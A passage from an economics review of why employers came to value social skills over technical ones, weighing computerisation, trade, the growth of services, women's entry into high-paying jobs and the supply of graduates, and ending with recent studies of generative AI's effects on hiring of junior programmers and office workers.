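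The experiment is a weak test of the coordination model, as its authors acknowledge. There were only six ways to divide the memory task, so even a perfect coordinator could not have added much. In a hospital or a software company, people have to find out over months who is good at what, and the gains from a better division of work could be far larger. Effort may also have mattered more in the laboratory than it would at work. Participants, mostly students with a median age of 26, earned a fixed amount however well their team did, so some probably had little reason to try hard until a teammate encouraged them.

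Whether team players help through coordination or effort, much of their contribution appears in other people's results. Scoring each person separately in the memory task would have credited that contribution to their teammates. Employers who judge staff individually make the same mistake, and may underpay people who work well with others. Pay data could therefore understate how much social skills raise output.

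## Did computers cause the change?

Computers probably caused part of the shift towards work that needs social skills, but most of the evidence is circumstantial. Social jobs grew fastest in the 1980s and 1990s, when offices were adopting personal computers, and the computers of that time could not negotiate or read a customer's mood. Deming says only that technological change "provides one possible explanation". Economists who have studied firms directly find that employers who invest in technology ask for more skill of almost every kind, including social skill, but this does not explain why demand for social skills grew faster than demand for mathematical skills.

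### Four ways technology could be responsible

The best-known explanation is that computers took over routine tasks and left people with varied work that they do in teams. People read each other's reactions using tacit knowledge, which they can't state as rules, so programmers had no rules to write down. Deming adds that the tasks machines cannot do usually become more valuable when machines do the tasks around them.

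Studies of individual firms support the view that computers made work more flexible. In 2002, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported that computers, skilled staff and giving workers more responsibility are complements. Caroli and Van Reenen found in 2001 that demand for unskilled workers fell in British and French workplaces that had cut layers of management and widened people's jobs. In 2007, Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw reported that valve factories with new computerised machinery needed operators with better technical and problem-solving skills. Deming takes this literature as clear evidence that computerisation made work less routine. He notes that nobody had yet connected it to social skills, which he does with his model of workers trading tasks. But less routine work can also call for more technical skill, as it did in the valve factories.

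A second possibility is that computers began to replace analytical work. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argued in 2014 that machines were starting to do tax preparation, financial management, searches of legal documents and some cancer diagnosis, all of which had been work for highly skilled people. On this view, technology kept advancing after 2000, and more tasks came to count as routine, including some of what mathematicians and engineers do.

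Beaudry, Green and Sand start from a slowdown in technology instead. They argue that firms needed many analytical workers while they were adopting computers, and fewer once the technology had matured. As a made-up example, suppose firms want 100 computer systems, add ten a year for ten years, and replace 5 per cent of their existing systems each year. In the tenth year they build 14.5 systems, the last ten plus 4.5 replacements for the 90 they already have. In the eleventh year they build only five replacements. Demand for builders falls by about two-thirds, although the systems are as useful as ever. Beaudry, Green and Sand think that graduates then took less skilled jobs and displaced the less educated people who used to hold them.

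The last explanation is that technical skills go out of date, which is why Deming and Noray think the pay advantage of an applied STEM degree fades so quickly. Negotiating skills presumably last longer, which gives a 40-year-old engineer a good reason to move into management. But this explains how pay changes over one person's career. To explain why technical jobs as a whole stopped growing around 2000, we would also need evidence that skills began to go out of date faster at about that time.

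| Explanation | What should happen to technical jobs | Where the change should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Computers left people with varied teamwork | Nonroutine ones grow along with social jobs | Firms and occupations that adopt the most computers |
| Computers took over analytical work | They shrink and don't recover | Occupations where software can do the analysis |
| The IT investment boom ended | They shrink after 2000, and recover only if investment does | Jobs that involve building and installing systems |
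| Technical skills go out of date | They pay well at first, then lose their advantage | Fields whose tools change fastest |

### Why the trends alone don't settle it

Occupational trends do little to distinguish between these explanations. Jobs that score high for routineness tend to score low for social skill, so the fall in routine work and the rise in social work are largely the same trend. The fall in routine work is therefore not independent evidence that computers caused the rise in social work. Anything else that closed factories or moved clerical work abroad would have produced a similar pattern.

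If software had replaced analytical work on a large scale after 2000, accountants should have been affected early, since tax preparation is a standard example of work that software can do. But in Deming's ranking for 2000 to 2012, accounting and finance had the sixth-largest gain in employment share among 21 managerial and professional groups outside STEM. Among STEM jobs, drafting and engineering did badly but computing did not. Software may therefore have replaced some technical work, but the pattern doesn't look like a general decline in analytical jobs.

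Explaining the change by the end of the IT boom raises a different problem. Beaudry, Green and Sand found weak growth across cognitive occupations as a whole, a group that includes managers, teachers and nurses. Deming uses their list of occupations and finds that the weak growth was in the STEM occupations, while the rest grew faster than in the 1990s. This is harder to reconcile with a theory about cognitive skill in general than with a narrower version, in which the workers who lost out were those who had been building the IT systems.

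The timing gives some support to the idea that technology caused the change. Katz finds that computerisation raised demand for graduates especially in the 1980s and 1990s, when the social content of American jobs also rose fastest. His updated version of the standard model, a race between technology and education, predicts a higher college wage premium in the 2020s than graduates actually receive. Something therefore weakened after the boom, though the model doesn't identify what. Much else changed in the 1980s and 1990s, so a better test would compare firms or places that computerised at different speeds.

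### Cities that the recession hit hard

Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, compared American cities that the recession of 2007 to 2009 hit hard with cities it affected less. They reason that firms put off reorganising while sales are good, because the disruption reduces output, and reorganise in a slump, when there is less output to lose. If so, technology should have changed jobs most where the slump was worst.

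They measured the slump by predicting each city's job growth from its mix of industries:

predicted growth = Σ (industry's share of the city's jobs × industry's national job growth)

The size of the shock is the fall in predicted job growth between 2006 and 2009. A city with many car factories has a large shock because car-making collapsed nationally, whatever local employers did. Using actual job growth would have mixed in local causes, such as people moving away.

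Hershbein and Kahn then examined nearly 100 million online advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015, covering 381 metropolitan areas. Detroit's shock was near the 90th percentile in size and Pittsburgh's near the 10th. In 2007, about a third of advertisements in each city stated an education requirement. By 2010 the share had risen in both, but by nearly 10 percentage points more in Detroit. The table gives the average gap between 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile cities, comparing advertisements within the same occupations.

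| Extra rise since 2007 in hard-hit cities (percentage points) | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any education requirement | 5.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Cognitive skill | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Computer skill | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

All the figures are statistically significant except the last one for computer skill. Unemployment rates in the two groups of cities had converged again by 2015, so the difference in what employers asked for lasted longer than the slump.

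Firms in hard-hit cities also bought more computers. Between 2006 and 2012, they added about 1.5 more personal computers for every worker they had before the recession than firms in lightly hit cities did. That figure is implausibly large for a typical office, and Hershbein and Kahn attribute it partly to a few extreme cases. The gap is smaller when they drop the outliers, and by 2014 it is no longer statistically significant. Before the recession, computer purchases had followed similar paths in both groups of cities, so the gap doesn't seem to continue an older trend.

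In hard-hit cities, firms near the top of the range for computer purchases raised their skill requirements by roughly 30 to 50 per cent more than firms near the bottom. Hershbein and Kahn found much the same result when they used the value of a firm's buildings and equipment instead of its computers. But they could not identify an outside factor that led some firms and not others to buy computers, so another factor could explain both changes. For example, well-run firms may buy more equipment and also write more demanding job advertisements.

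Upskilling was strongest in clerical, administrative and sales jobs. Pay in those jobs rose relative to others in hard-hit cities, and employment did not fall behind. Production jobs had more layoffs, and their employment stayed low, but they had no lasting rise in requirements. Computers therefore seem to have replaced some routine workers and changed the work of others. They can make a social job more analytical, as in Hershbein and Kahn's example of a salesperson who used to spend most of the day on client relations and may now have to analyse data to decide which packages to offer.

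They mention social skills only in a footnote, which reports that a combined measure of social requirements gave results very similar to those for cognitive and computer skills. This is some of the best evidence that employers asked for more social skill as part of a technological reorganisation, but it does not show that demand for social skill grew more than demand for the other skills. A simultaneous rise in demand for all these skills does not explain why jobs high in mathematics and low in social skill lost ground.

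### Were employers just being choosy?

Employers can also ask for more because good applicants are easy to find. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2020), in *Upskilling*, tested this idea using the same recession and source of advertisements, and concluded that it explains part of the rise in requirements. The share of advertisements asking for at least a bachelor's degree rose by more than 10 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, then fell as the labour market recovered. Within an occupation, each extra percentage point of state unemployment went with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the share of advertisements requiring a degree, and 0.8 points in the share requiring four or more years of experience.

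Unemployment is also high where firms are reorganising, so Modestino and colleagues looked for a rise in job seekers that employers had not caused. They used the withdrawal of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans a year to the domestic labour force between 2009 and 2012. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans. Veterans might choose to settle where hiring is strong, so the researchers also predicted where they would live from their state of birth. The effects were similar in size, even when the researchers compared advertisements from the same firm for the same job title.

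The extra job seekers account for an estimated 18 to 25 per cent of the rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. A 2015 draft of the study put the share at roughly 30 per cent.

Hershbein and Kahn accept that some employers were opportunistic but deny that this was the main cause. They object to earlier versions of the rival work, which in their account attributed the whole pattern to opportunism and relied heavily on 2012 data. As the table above shows, the extra rise in education requirements more than halved between 2010 and 2012, then returned to nearly its old level. Modestino and colleagues use data for 2007, 2010 and 2012, so they would have seen the dip and missed the recovery. Hershbein and Kahn also get similar results when they control for unemployment and quit rates among educated workers in each city. Firms kept 60 to 70 per cent of the increases they made between 2007 and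 2010 until at least 2015, which is a long time for opportunism to last.

The two findings are compatible. If plentiful applicants explain a quarter of the rise, technology could explain much of the rest, but it should not be credited with all of it. Employers also seem to have written fuller advertisements, as the share listing any specific skill rose from 73 per cent in 2007 to 91 per cent in the following period. Hershbein and Kahn allow for this by counting cognitive and computer skills only among advertisements that list some skill, but that removes only part of the effect.

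### What software did to office jobs

A more direct approach is to compare a job before and after the employer adds software to it. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, did this for secretaries, clerks and other office support staff, whose share of American employment fell from nearly 17 per cent in 1980 to below 13 per cent. They counted the software named in each job advertisement, such as spreadsheets and word processors, and followed firms that advertised the same job title in the same area more than once.

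When a firm listed one more piece of software, it asked for about 0.12 more years of experience for the same job title. It was also more likely to state an education requirement and, when it did, more likely to ask for a degree. To check the timing, Dillender and Forsythe looked at firms whose office job advertisements mentioned no software in 2007 or 2010 but did later. Education requirements jumped in the year the software appeared and stayed higher for up to two years. These firms had already been asking for somewhat more education, so the software was probably not the only cause.

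The tasks also changed, though not uniformly towards social ones. Advertisements that named more software also named more management, writing, research, legal, accounting and human-resources tasks, but fewer sales, customer-service and marketing tasks. Dillender and Forsythe interpret this as managers and professionals handing work down to better-qualified assistants. An assistant who helps to manage a project probably needs to coordinate with more people. But if computers freed staff to spend more time with customers, one would expect more sales and customer-service tasks, not fewer.

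A 2018 study of newspaper advertisements by Atalay and colleagues fits the teamwork explanation even less well. According to Dillender and Forsythe's summary, it found that new technology in an occupation was associated with more nonroutine analytical tasks and fewer tasks of other kinds. If that holds generally, computers pushed jobs towards analysis before 2000, and interactive work within occupations must have grown partly for other reasons.

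Dillender and Forsythe also measured the effect on whole local labour markets. Because places choose their own technology, the researchers predicted each area's adoption from national trends in office software and the area's historical mix of jobs. A one-standard-deviation increase in office technology cut office support employment by about 1 percentage point. It raised pay by more than 3 per cent for graduates in office support, while pay in other occupations fell by about 1 per cent for graduates and 4 per cent for people without degrees. Total employment rose, but nearly all the gains went to women with degrees. If the software had only replaced office workers, their relative pay should have fallen, so Dillender and Forsythe conclude that it mainly made the remaining staff more productive.

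### Social skills in innovative firms

British data link technology to social skills among workers with little formal education. *The Innovation Premium to Soft Skills in Low-Skilled Occupations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) matched the pay records of about 164,000 employees to their employers' research and development spending between 2004 and 2016. After allowing for lasting differences between individuals, it found that people in low-skilled occupations earned about 6 per cent more at the most research-intensive firms than at firms that did no research. People in high-skilled occupations gained little or nothing.

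Their explanation is that innovative firms depend more on how well their junior and senior staff work together. In their model, the output from a task is

output = λ × q × Q + (1 − λ) × (q + Q)

where q is the quality of the worker in the low-skilled job, Q is the quality of the worker in the high-skilled job, and λ is how much they depend on each other. Suppose Q is 10. Improving the junior worker by one unit adds 1 to output if λ is zero, 5.5 if λ is one half, and 10 if λ is 1. An unreliable assistant does little harm to a colleague who works independently, but can waste most of the time of one who relies on her. Employers can't see reliability or teamwork on a CV, so a firm that has found a good assistant will pay to keep her.

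Aghion and colleagues used seven O*NET questions to score λ for each occupation. Among low-skilled workers, the share in high-scoring occupations rises from about 10 per cent at firms with no research spending to about a third at the most research-intensive firms. For workers in those occupations with under five years' service, each extra year with the same employer raised pay by about 1 percentage point more at firms that did research than at firms that did not. This estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference disappears when the sample includes people with up to 15 years' service.

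The score mixes teamwork with responsibility. Some of the seven questions are about leading others and adjusting to what they do, but others are about how serious a mistake would be and how exact the work must be. A crane operator could score high on the seriousness of mistakes without having to persuade anybody. Research spending is also a loose measure of technology, and it doesn't show how many computers a firm uses.

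In later versions, the same economists put less weight on innovation. In *Social Skills and the Individual Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2024) followed about 39,000 British workers aged 19 to 39 with at most the equivalent of a high-school education. Pay grew about half a percentage point a year faster in occupations where social skills matter most than in others, even after they controlled for the job's cognitive demands and for lasting differences between worker-firm pairs. Over ten years, the difference adds up to roughly 3 to 5 per cent. Workers also left social jobs sooner, which fits the idea that it takes time to learn who is good at them. The extra growth was larger in firms with more educated colleagues.

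That finding fits Deming's view that social skills help people combine their different strengths, but it concerns colleagues and would hold even in a firm without computers. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) also make a narrower claim about who benefits in *Wage Growth of Less Educated Workers*, referring to "a significant fraction" of less educated workers. Technology may raise the return to social skill by bringing more graduates into a firm, but any other change that brought in more graduates might do the same.

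### Which explanation fits the STEM rebound?

Economists developed all four explanations before they could see most of the rebound in STEM employment that began after 2010. Deming's data end in 2012 and Hershbein and Kahn's in 2015. Testing the explanations against the rebound therefore requires inference, but the rebound does count against some of them.

The growth counts most against the idea that computers had permanently replaced analytical work. Most of it was in computer occupations, where people work with code and explicit rules all day, so one would have expected software to replace them early. One could reasonably reply that technology creates new technical tasks while it automates old ones, but then the explanation no longer predicts a decline.

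The boom-and-bust explanation does better, as long as there can be a second boom. American investment in software and computing equipment fell steeply after 2000 and had largely recovered by 2023. In the example of the 100 systems, firms would have to start building again if they decided they needed a new kind of system, such as cloud computing or machine learning. The drop in technical demand after 2000 would then have been a pause between waves of investment. The explanation also implies that demand will fall again when the current wave ends.

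The turnover of technical skills helps to explain who benefited. In Josten and colleagues' advertisements, machine learning went from being absent to carrying the largest pay premium within a few years. Such a market favours recent graduates over people trained on older tools. But skills that go out of date at a steady rate would not make the total number of technical jobs slump and then rebound.

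The teamwork explanation fits the rebound easily, perhaps too easily. Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to raise demand for nonroutine problem-solving as well as for complex communication, and much of software development is problem-solving. They would therefore have predicted growth in STEM jobs, but would struggle to explain the stall after 2000.

Most plausibly, computers slowly made many jobs less routine while hiring of technical workers rose and fell with investment in IT. The investment cycle can't be the main reason that jobs requiring social skills grew, because managerial and professional jobs outside STEM gained employment share both in the 1990s boom and in the slump that followed.

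## Can trade, the growth of services or changes in the workforce explain it instead?

Trade, an ageing population and a better-educated workforce probably each account for some of the growth in demand for social skills. Deming accepts that offshoring, trade and the move towards services explain part of the pattern, though he doesn't say how much. A convincing explanation has to show why both pay and employment rose in social jobs, and why most of the growth came before 2000.

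### Trade and offshoring

A firm can move work abroad most easily when it can write down exactly what it wants and check the result later. That is true of sewing shirts to a pattern, but not of persuading a department store to stock them. If American firms send the sewing abroad and keep the sales team at home, jobs that need social skills become a larger share of American employment, even if no firm wants more social skill than before.

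Multinationals do divide their work roughly this way. Oldenski (2011), in *Export Versus FDI and the Communication of Complex Information*, finds that they are more likely to keep activities at headquarters that require complex communication within the firm. But firms also tend to produce in the customer's country when they need to talk to customers directly, so an American consultancy with German clients will create some of its social jobs in Germany.

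Offshoring seems to affect pay too. Oldenski (2012) found that among American firms between 2002 and 2008, more offshoring was associated with lower pay in routine occupations and higher pay in nonroutine occupations that involve a lot of communication. Median pay fell relative to pay at both the 75th and 25th percentiles.

The evidence on which jobs firms keep at home is weaker. Becker, Ekholm and Muendler (2012), in *Offshoring and the Onshore Composition of Tasks and Skills*, found that German multinationals that moved work abroad shifted towards more interactive and less routine tasks at home, but the estimated shift was small. Grimm and Kim (2017) matched American manufacturers' foreign investments to the jobs in their domestic plants. Firms that invested more abroad generally also had higher demand for labour at home, except for routine and automated work. These studies cover multinationals,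 whereas many of the fastest-growing social jobs were in schools and hospitals, which rarely move work abroad.

Chinese imports could have had a similar effect by closing American factories. In *Untangling Trade and Technology*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compared American local labour markets between 1980 and 2007. Areas whose industries competed with Chinese goods lost many jobs, particularly in manufacturing and among people without a college education. Areas that specialised in routine work, which computers could take over, had no net loss of jobs, but their employment shifted away from middle-paid occupations.

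Autor and colleagues also found that the effect of trade grew in the 2000s as imports accelerated. That is too late to explain most of the rise in the average social content of American jobs, which was fast in the 1980s and 1990s and slight afterwards. Trade fits the slump in STEM jobs after 2000 better, because engineers and drafters fared worst and many of them work for manufacturers. But this is only a guess, since the losses that Autor and colleagues measured fell most heavily on people without degrees.

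Deming has another reason to doubt that offshoring is the main cause. Karabarbounis and Neiman found that workers' share of business income fell in China and India as well as in rich countries. If rich countries had simply sent their labour-intensive work to China and India, the share there should have risen.

### Health care, schools and management

Ageing populations need more nursing, and countries tend to spend more of their income on health and education as they get richer. Both trends create jobs that involve dealing with people, and neither has much to do with computers.

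Deming's figures for 2000 to 2012 fit the services explanation well. Among 21 managerial and professional groups outside STEM, the five whose share of employment grew most were schoolteachers, managers, nurses, health technicians and health therapists. Four of the five work mainly in schools or health care.

Ageing explains the growth in the number of social jobs better than it explains the rise in their pay. An ageing population would create more caring jobs if enough people were willing to do the work at the existing wage. But *Identifying the Multiple Skills in SBTC* found that, among social jobs, pay rose mainly in leadership jobs, and ageing would not obviously raise the pay of managers in banks or software firms.

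Deming still finds the trend when he leaves out managers, health care workers and teachers, and he also controls for changes in industry, education and sex. To see how the industry control works, suppose that 80 per cent of hospital jobs and 20 per cent of factory jobs are social, and that there are no other employers. If hospitals grow from 20 to 40 per cent of employment, social jobs rise from 32 to 44 per cent of the total, even though the mix of jobs within hospitals and factories has not changed. Comparing hospitals only with hospitals, and factories only with factories, removes this 12-point rise. If social jobs also rise from 20 to 30 per cent of factory employment, they reach 50 per cent of the total, and only the extra 6 points remain after the control.

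Deming's chart of average social content over time doesn't fully control for changes in the mix of workers. He groups workers by industry, education and sex, and says this implicitly allows for such changes. But he weights each group by its employment each year, so the average would still rise if a group with many social jobs expanded. His regressions control for the mix directly, which makes them better evidence, and they generally support the growing importance of social skills.

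Even a perfect control for industry would not rule out every explanation other than technology. If a manufacturer moves its assembly line to Mexico and keeps its sales staff, trade has made its average job more social, but the control does not remove this change because it happens within manufacturing. The control can also remove some of the effect of technology. Autor and Dorn argued in 2013 that low-paid service jobs grew because computers replaced routine production work and could not replace service work. If they are right, computers caused part of the growth of services.

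The growth of hospitals and schools also can't explain the changes in work within job titles that appear in the newspaper advertisements. Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues (2017), in *The Evolving U.S. Occupational Structure*, found that changes within occupations accounted for at least as much of the decline in routine work between 1960 and 2000 as the movement of workers between occupations.

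### Women in high-paying jobs

The entry of millions of women into paid work does not seem to explain the shift towards social skills. If women tend to have better social skills than men, their entry could have increased the supply of those skills, but that should have lowered the relative pay of social jobs. Instead, their relative pay rose, and the return to social skill grew slightly more among men than among women.

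Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2018), in *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women in the High-Skilled Labor Market*, argue that demand for social skills changed the jobs women hold, rather than the other way round. Between 1980 and 2016, the number of American women aged 20 to 64 with a degree rose from 8.9 million to 31.6 million, a much larger increase than among men. The share of female graduates in managerial, professional and technical occupations still rose from 54 to 59 per cent, although so many new graduates might have been expected to struggle to find good jobs. The share of male graduates in these occupations fell from 66 to 62 per cent, and women gained on men in every state.

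Women's share of the graduates in these occupations rose from 37.6 to 52.9 per cent because women took a larger share of the jobs within most of the occupations, not because nursing and teaching grew. Cortes and colleagues calculate that if every occupation had kept its 1980 balance of men and women and only its size had changed, the female share would have fallen slightly, to 37.0 per cent.

The researchers ranked occupations by their demand for social skills in the 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles and the 2016 edition of O*NET. Higher-paying occupations moved up the ranking relative to lower-paying ones. When an occupation's score rose by one standard deviation more than average, women's share of its graduate jobs rose by an extra 3.4 percentage points.

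Such a link could arise in several ways. Employers may have needed more social skill and hired women to provide it, as the researchers believe. Their view relies on psychological studies, which they take as given, that find women better on average at tasks such as recognising emotions. Women may also have entered these occupations for other reasons, and government analysts may then have rated the work as more social because more women were doing it.

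Cortes and colleagues check this with the newspaper advertisements, which employers wrote to attract applicants rather than to describe existing staff. Women's share also rose more in occupations whose advertisements mentioned social skills increasingly often. A one-standard-deviation rise in an occupation's social score between 1980 and 2000 was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in women's relative pay there. If a growing supply of women had driven the change, their pay should have lagged in the occupations that became more social.

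The third check uses men's pay, which should not reflect discrimination against women. In 1980, after allowing for age, education, race and place of birth, men earned only about 1 per cent more in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher for social skill. By 2000, the difference was about 15 per cent. Part of this increase may come from better measurement, because the 1977 dictionary recorded only whether a job needed a particular social trait, while O*NET grades the level needed. But better measurement is unlikely to explain why the advertisements show the same pattern.

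The link between social content and women's share disappears after 2000, and the pay premium for social occupations stops rising. In the published version of *The Growing Importance of Social Tasks in High-Paying Occupations*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2023) conclude that growth in social tasks can account for an important fraction of women's movement into high-paying occupations relative to men. On this evidence, women's move into these jobs was more a result of the demand for social skills than a cause of it.

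### More graduates

Among the alternatives to technology, the growing number of graduates is one of the stronger explanations. When few people have degrees, a firm may give its one analyst a project to do alone. When graduates are plentiful, it can split the project among five specialists, who then have to coordinate. If most applicants have the technical knowledge, firms may also become choosier and pick those who work well with others.

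Cortes and colleagues test this by estimating how much each occupation paid in each American state in 1980 and 2000. They find that social occupations paid better in states where more people had degrees. If a state's share of graduates was 10 percentage points higher, the pay premium for an occupation one standard deviation more social was about 2 points higher for women and 3 for men.

The growth in graduates can therefore explain some of the rise in the premium. The table shows this rise between 1980 and 2000 in log points, which are close to percentages.

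| Controls | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| None for graduates | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| State's share of graduates | 7.6 | 8.6 |
| Share of graduates, plus the cognitive, routine and manual content of jobs | 5.4 | 5.0 |

Allowing for graduates alone removes about a fifth of the rise. The controls in the last row remove about half, but some of that reduction comes from the other job features.

States with many graduates differ from other states in ways that could also matter. They may have more head offices or have adopted computers earlier, and graduates may have moved to places where work requiring social skills already paid well. The researchers do not identify how the effect works, but suggest that firms may have developed new technology to suit a more educated workforce.

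Deming's comparison of the two NLSY cohorts hardly changes when he controls for education, but that does not rule out this explanation. He controls for each worker's own schooling, whereas the explanation depends on how many graduates are around them. Two people with the same degree may work in places with very different numbers of graduates.

Other changes in the workforce are weaker explanations. The longer tail of low test scores may have reduced the measured return to cognitive skill, but it doesn't explain why the return to social skill rose. The surplus of job seekers after 2008 came too late to explain a trend that began in the 1980s.

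### Do people simply like social work?

Krueger and Schkade found in 2008 that gregarious people tend to take jobs with more social interaction, and suggested that they accept lower pay to get it.

Deming's results suggest that young workers may once have accepted lower pay to work with other people. In the NLSY79, people aged 25 to 33 earned about 1 per cent less after moving to an occupation ten percentiles higher in social skill, with the job's mathematical content held constant. In the NLSY97, the same kind of move came with about 1.6 per cent more pay. A preference for working with people could explain the pay cut in the older cohort, but not the change to a pay rise in the younger one.

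Rising demand explains both the reversal and the growth in social jobs' share of employment more simply than a change in young people's preferences does. If young people had become less willing to do social jobs, employers would have had to pay them extra, but the jobs would also have become harder to fill, which doesn't fit with their growing share of employment.

### What the rival explanations leave over

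These studies don't give a single figure for how much of the change remains unexplained. The table above suggests that roughly half to four-fifths of the rise in the pay premium for social occupations is left after allowing for graduates. Deming found that social jobs still grew relative to others after controlling for industry, education and sex, but he doesn't give the fraction of that growth that was left.

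The remainder includes everything the researchers did not measure or measured badly, so it cannot simply be credited to computers. Managers may have taken up teamwork because other firms were doing it, and a broad industry category such as health care can hide a shift from laboratories to home care. Errors in the skill scores also end up in the remainder. Conversely, some of the effect of technology may be counted under the rival explanations, because firms need cheap communications to run a factory or a call centre on another continent.

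## How has demand for social and technical skills changed since generative AI arrived?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers have advertised fewer jobs for junior programmers and for office work that AI can largely do, and more jobs that involve building AI. It is much less clear whether they now want more social skills. In the jobs where AI matters most, requirements for social skills fell by a few per cent in American and European advertisements but rose in Canadian ones. Interest rates also rose and a hiring boom at technology firms ended during these years, so AI probably did not cause all of the change.

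Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code or images from written instructions. To find out which jobs it affects, most researchers use a measure of AI exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already helping with. Highly exposed occupations include both technical jobs, such as software development, and social ones, such as customer service.

### Junior programmers and office workers

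The clearest change is in software. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used US postings from Lightcast, the firm formerly called Burning Glass Technologies. They compared advertisements for software developers that asked for up to three years' experience with those that asked for four or more, over the 12 months before and after ChatGPT's release. In simplified form, they estimate:

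log vacancies = δ × junior + θ × (junior × after ChatGPT) + controls

θ is the extra change in junior vacancies once ChatGPT was available. It comes out at −0.151, which means that junior vacancies fell by about 14 per cent relative to senior ones. Junior software vacancies also fell by 11 to 13 per cent more than one would expect from the change in junior vacancies elsewhere in computing. In mechanical engineering, where AI could do less of a junior's work, the balance between junior and senior vacancies showed no clear break.

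Employers also asked for more experience in the jobs they still advertised. The average requirement for software developers rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later. Nearly all of the increase came from higher requirements under the same job titles.

Payroll records, unlike job advertisements, can show whether firms hired fewer people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers had no comparable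 gap, and most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them.

The same records show no widespread job loss. Employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted occupations by how people use Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to it. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly work alongside it.

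In France, the fall extended beyond programmers. Maurin (2026), in *Generative AI and the Changing Demand for Skills*, used administrative records of vacancies, applications and hires. He compared two groups, IT specialists and office jobs that often required IT skills, with occupations that had required none before ChatGPT. Postings and hires fell in both groups, mainly after professional AI tools spread in late 2023, and a smaller share of the remaining advertisements listed IT skills. Each posting attracted more applicants, who were on average younger and less educated than before.

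French employers therefore seem to have asked office staff for less technical skill, while American software firms have asked for more experience. AI could explain both changes if it has made the ability to produce code or a spreadsheet less scarce, because office staff would then need less of that ability themselves, and software firms would want people experienced enough to check what the AI produces. But the two studies cover different jobs and measure different requirements, and American firms may have asked for more experience simply because experienced applicants were available.

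Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity*, studied nearly all US vacancies from 2019 to March 2025 and had ChatGPT rate more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations. *Enhance or Eliminate* (SUFE, 2026), a Harvard Business School article reposted by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, gives the main results. After ChatGPT's release, postings fell by 13 per cent in occupations with a lot of structured, repetitive work and grew by 20 per cent in those with more analytical, technical or creative work. Advertisements for the jobs most open to automation also listed 7 per cent fewer skills.

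The growing group is made up of the occupations that gain most from AI on this scoring. They combine tasks AI can do with tasks that need a person, and they tend to use both social and hands-on technical skills. Examples include microbiologists, financial analysts and clinical neuropsychologists.

Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market* describes a study of over 3 million postings on a global freelance platform, from about a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. Demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 per cent compared with what the researchers would have expected without ChatGPT, while demand grew for work that ChatGPT complements or does not affect.

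Pay has moved less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms adjusted headcount rather than base salaries, and Maurin finds that posted wages in France did not rise. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compares American occupations with different exposure to AI and finds that earnings rose in highly exposed ones after ChatGPT, while unemployment did not change. The rise may partly reflect firms hiring fewer juniors, which would increase average pay in an occupation even if nobody got a raise.

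### Rewriting jobs or hiring for different ones

Employers can respond to AI by hiring for different jobs, or by changing what they ask of people in the same ones. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, separated the two using 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They measured exposure to AI by having a language model extract the tasks in each advertisement and judge whether current AI tools could substantially cut the time each takes. They averaged exposure over groups of jobs with the same occupation, industry and seniority. They then split the change in exposure much as Atalay and colleagues did with newspaper advertisements, but counted the overlap between the two parts separately. From the third quarter of 2023, average exposure was lower than before. Hiring for different jobs accounts for 52 per cent of the fall, rewriting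 for 39.5 per cent and the overlap for the rest. Among senior jobs, about 71 per cent of the fall came from hiring for different jobs, while among junior jobs all three parts contributed.

Scores that give each occupation a fixed level of exposure would miss the rewriting, just as Deming's fixed scores missed changes within occupations before 2000. However, the timing does not clearly point to AI. Exposure stopped rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and partly recovered after 2023, while firms' use of AI kept growing. The most exposed industries include finance, professional services and information, so part of the rise and fall could reflect the boom and slowdown in hiring there.

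### Have employers asked for more social skill?

Jobs exposed to AI can decline without growth in jobs that rely on social skills, so the skills required in job advertisements matter too. Feimi, Gathmann and colleagues (2026), in *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms*, analysed 75 million advertisements from Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg between September 2018 and December 2023. They used a language model to extract skills from the text and a trained classifier to group them. They then estimated how skill requirements within each detailed occupation changed as AI improved at the abilities that occupation uses.

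| Skill group | Share of advertisements, 2018–2023 (%) | Growth in demand, 2018 to 2023 (%) | Yearly change within occupations linked to rising AI exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2 | 29 | +13.2% |
| Prediction | 4 | 21 | +8.6% |
| Data | 28 | 16 | +2.5% |
| Judgment | 28 | 17 | No clear change |
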